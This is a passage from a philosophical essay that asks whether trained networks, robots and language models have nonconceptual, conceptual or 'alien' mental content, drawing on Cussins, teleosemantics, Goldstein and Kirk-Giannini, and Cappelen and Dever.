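In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues trained a more recent network to track its position from its own movements and to produce output from which that position could be recovered. Its units came to respond to particular places, as "place cells" do in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats and humans use to find their way. Chrisley and Holland had already remarked that place cells sound very much like their own network's systematic codes. The newer network has no language, so it is a fair test of whether Cussins's theory can attribute content to such a system.

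This network has at most some of the relevant abilities. It can keep track of where it is, as a desert ant can, but the ant uses its record to get home, whereas the network doesn't choose the movements it tracks. Robots can do more, and *GLAM* (2026) describes one that found a plant in an unfamiliar office without a map or the plant's coordinates. It built up a memory of the office as it moved, and in another demonstration it used such a memory to find a plant it had seen earlier. That robot takes its instructions in words, so it isn't a pure example either. But it links its camera input to points in space, and it is easy to imagine a version that would go to whatever was in a photograph. A wordless robot like that could locate a thing and return to it, which are abilities of the kind Cussins mentions.

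Nobody has given any reason to think that these abilities are available to either network in experience. When Cussins raises his hand to a point above his ear, he knows that he can do it and can imagine the stages. Chrisley and Holland's network can go through a route without moving, which looks a little like imagining it, but prediction alone isn't evidence of experience, because human brains make many predictions that the person never experiences. So by Cussins's criterion, we have no grounds for saying that either network presents the world in any way.

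The answer may change if we replace experience with the functional condition that Bermúdez and Macpherson proposed. The wordless office robot would plausibly meet this condition because it can use information to control its actions. The network of Pettersen and colleagues controls nothing, so it would not. But DF's success at posting cards suggests that the condition is too weak.

Suppose someone interferes with a network that tracks position, so that every step registers as a step and a half. Its output will soon indicate a place it hasn't reached, just as ants whose legs had been shortened began to search before they got to the nest. Teleosemantics can count this as an error because training kept the connection strengths that made the output match the position, much as natural selection kept the ants that got home.

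Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use an example to show how much might depend on training. A network called SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her credit. The arithmetic inside the network doesn't explain this, because the same initial program could have come to assess people's politics if its programmers had used different data. A natural answer is that the programmers trained it on millions of old cases and corrected it whenever its score differed from a human assessor's.

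The fact that people choose what a network is trained to do doesn't by itself show that such functions belong to them and not to the network. A farmer decides which sheepdogs to breed from, and a sheepdog's sense of where the sheep are is still its own. But a thermometer also has a function, and few would say that it has a view of its own about the temperature. A sheepdog needs food and avoids pain whatever the farmer wants, while a network, like a thermometer, has no needs. If content requires a creature for whom things can go well or badly, then training can't give a network content.

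If training is enough, teleosemantics implies that the altered network is wrong about where it is. Cussins's condition implies that the network doesn't take things to be any way at all, so it can't be wrong. The two theories can also disagree in the other direction. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory its states have no functions and represent nothing. But if it has experiences like Davidson's, and knows from them how to reach for a nearby mug, it seems to meet Cussins's condition, so neither theory is simply a stricter version of the other. Knowing all of a network's connections wouldn't settle which theory to apply, although such knowledge was supposed to be the advantage of studying networks.

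Chrisley and Holland's results do help with a different problem, how definite an error can be. After training on a bad route, their network may have the same code on squares A and B. As with the frog, one could then say either that the network wrongly represents A when it is on B, or that on both squares it correctly represents a place that feels like 1001. After a good route, the code for A leads to predictions that are correct only for A. If that code became active on B, the network's predictions would be false for nearly every neighbouring square, and it would be much more natural to say that it had mistaken B for A.

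The representations in Chrisley and Holland's network recombine to some extent. The network can combine any location code with any of the eight moves, including combinations that were absent from its training. However, it has succeeded only with steps that the agent has taken at some time. Suppose the agent has never gone south from its home square but has reached the square below by going east, then south, then west. Chrisley and Holland thought it would be very significant if the network could predict that one step south leads to the same square, but they left this for future work. The Alsatians did something similar when they cut straight across from one piece of meat to the other.

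A location code also combines only with moves, so it is at best like the bee's representation of nectar. It may count as a concept by the weakest standards, since the network distinguishes A from B without any current stimulus, but it does not meet the generality constraint.

On some theories, even a learner without language could have beliefs. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) attribute to Stalnaker the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. They point out that, on this view, a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. Stalnaker takes the content of a belief to be a set of possible worlds, so a program could have beliefs in this sense without having any concepts.

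### Language models with bodies

A language model learns mainly by predicting text. It is nearly the opposite of the wordless robot, since it can discuss mugs at length but cannot pick one up by itself. Engineers have recently connected such models to robots, with mixed results.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine models on controlling a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, November 2026). Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written during practice. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing the packages in its way. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in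 the rack, and no model got any laundry into a washing machine.

Even the walking was not entirely the models' own work, since they wrote code while a separate controller kept the robot balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Anthropic, which develops language models, likewise found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. This division of labour doesn't by itself disqualify the models. The adult who lifts her mug doesn't control her individual muscles either, and if Milner and Goodale are right, she doesn't consciously set the width of her grip.

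The way the models act fits Grush's theory less well. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, an earlier version of Astra could specify exactly where a gripper should go, but it had to pause for seconds before each movement. On Grush's theory, an experience gets its spatial content from skills the subject can use at once. A model that works out where to put the gripper is more like the person who has to infer that a sound came from the left. The notes a model saves during practice are closer to advice, but the code it saves may be closer to a skill, since it can run again without fresh reasoning.

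Laurente-Ticong also describes a test in which Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile. Seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once. For the adult at the table, part of seeing that a mug is full is being ready to lift it slowly. The models' failure was one of skill, and a clumsy person can still understand the word "fragile". But the test shows that such a system can accept the sentence "the dish is fragile" without being able to handle the dish accordingly.

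Networks that engineers train specifically for robots have different strengths from language models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* compared results on a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra did well when a task required some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and badly when it required precision, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised models were more precise but could not cope with changes in what the instructions meant. These results show only that a system can be good at one kind of task and bad at the other. They don't show that the language model has the concepts and the specialised models have the nonconceptual contents, because a system can be precise without experiencing anything, and solving a puzzle in words doesn't show what the words mean to the system.

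Some failures do look like errors of representation. In *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026), a robot controlled by a language model searched a simulated house for objects. It succeeded if it announced that it had found its target while the target was visible and within a metre. In 20 of the 25 failed episodes, it announced this too early. The motors had carried out the controller's commands, and the mistake was in what the robot took to be the case. The simple robot that closed its gripper on a poster did not allow this distinction, because its failure could equally have been mechanical.

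### Beliefs and concepts without experience

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems built around language models have beliefs and desires. They focus on "language agents", which combine a model with a file that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences. In 2023, researchers put 25 such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, which had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked them what they would like to do, and included their suggestions in its plans. This agent seems to believe that there will be a party, if having a belief means being disposed to act in certain ways or behaving in ways best explained by attributing the belief.

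Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case is weaker on theories that tie belief to experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that the dispositions that make up a belief include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that, on his view, a system without experiences could be at most a borderline believer, but they answer that most theories of belief have no such requirement. They say that if intelligent aliens arrived, we could know that the aliens had beliefs without being sure whether they were conscious. This is plausible for belief, but Cussins's condition is about how things seem to a subject. It is much harder to see how we could know that things seem some way to the aliens while doubting that they are conscious.

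Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory that has the right content, but their argument also leaves open what gives the sentence that content. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, warn that a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" might not mean that Lucie is high risk, since it could be using English words to express contents of its own. They also expect familiar AI systems to have nothing like desires, and to have states that resemble beliefs only by analogy. The Smallville agent makes this last claim look too strong, because its sentence about the party led it to do things that would be hard to understand unless the sentence meant what it means in English.

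Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect these questions with moral status. All the main theories of wellbeing hold that how well a life goes depends partly on the subject's mental states, and some hold that it depends on whether the subject's desires are satisfied. If language agents have desires, those theories imply that things can go well or badly for them, perhaps even if they are not conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this, but they think the uncertainty should change how people treat language agents.

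Whether language models have concepts depends on the standard used, as it did for the scrub-jay. Language models are strongest at combining representations freely and stating reasons, which are the jay's weakest areas. They readily describe a crab that skis in a graduation gown, and they can explain why something is probably a mug and not a vase. Stating a reason isn't quite the same as judging for that reason, since a model could give an answer first and then produce a suitable justification. People sometimes do this too, and nobody denies that they have concepts because of it. By most standards philosophers have proposed, the case that a current language model has concepts is at least as good as the case that a jay does.

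Cussins explains thought in terms of experience, but a language model may have thoughts without having had any experiences. He has a fairly good reply to this objection. The text that models learn from was written by people who had found their way around the world and named what they found. A model that learns to use "judge" from this text may acquire the concept much as a child acquires it from adults, with most of the stabilization already done. If so, language models show that an individual system can have concepts without first having experiences, but not that there could have been concepts if nobody had ever experienced anything.

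The reply is a problem for Cussins's theory, which was meant to explain what it is to grasp a concept as well as how concepts first arose. If a language model grasps the concept of a mug without any ability to find or hold one in experience, then such abilities are not necessary for grasping it. Cussins could deny that the model grasps the concept, but he would need a reason besides its lack of experience, because that reason alone would assume what he has to show. The broken dishes may provide one, but only if understanding "fragile" requires some idea of how to handle fragile things, and a person paralysed from birth seems to understand the word perfectly well.

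### Contents that human beings lack

So far the question has been whether artificial systems have contents like ours. Cappelen and Dever think they might also have "alien" contents, which people cannot express. Suppose life expectancy is falling in some community and nobody knows why. Researchers give an AI system medical records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data, and it identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may all be instances of that factor, although no human concept, such as "disease" or "violence", applies to all of them.

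In Cappelen and Dever's next example, we no longer know even that the system is sorting things into a category. An AI system makes maps and is free to improve its methods. It gradually adopts stranger projections and geometries, mixes spatial relations with political ones, and makes the meaning of each symbol depend on all the others. Eventually its maps might represent the area very well but be impossible for anyone to read.

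Alien content is easy to confuse with nonconceptual content. Content is nonconceptual when the system that has it need not possess the concepts a theorist would use to specify it, and alien when the theorist lacks the concepts or other resources to specify it. The data-mining system's category could be alien and still be a concept by any standard, if the system can reason with it and combine it freely with other concepts. The infant's view of the mug is probably nonconceptual but not very alien, since adults also see mugs and were once infants themselves. The maps could be both, because maps lack subject-predicate structure and nobody knows how to describe what these maps represent.

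Cappelen and Dever add that a language model might express contents that have no truth conditions, such as constraints on probabilities. These contents differ from those of Cussins's marine animal, which lack truth conditions because the animal is too simple to have a use for them. A dry day doesn't refute someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain. But if it rains on only 20 per cent of the days for which she gives that figure, her forecasts are faulty. So a content may be open to criticism even if no single fact makes it true or false.

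Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to deal with an alien content that we can't translate. The first is to find a content of our own that corresponds to it. "I am in pain" doesn't mean the same as "ouch", since it reports a pain and "ouch" expresses one, but someone who treats them as equivalent will get by in most conversations. The second is to learn the alien content by joining in its use. We could introduce a new word for whatever the data-mining system has found, and let the system's sorting determine what the word applies to.

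Both suggestions have counterparts in Chrisley's work. The row of predictions that specifies a location code is a bridge, because it describes what the code does in terms we already understand. A picture from Chrisley and Parthemore's robot is supposed to do more, by giving the viewer an experience like the one it specifies. That may be possible when the perceiver is enough like us. It probably isn't possible for the maps, and a new word wouldn't help much either, because we can defer to a system about which things fall into a category only if it sorts things into categories.
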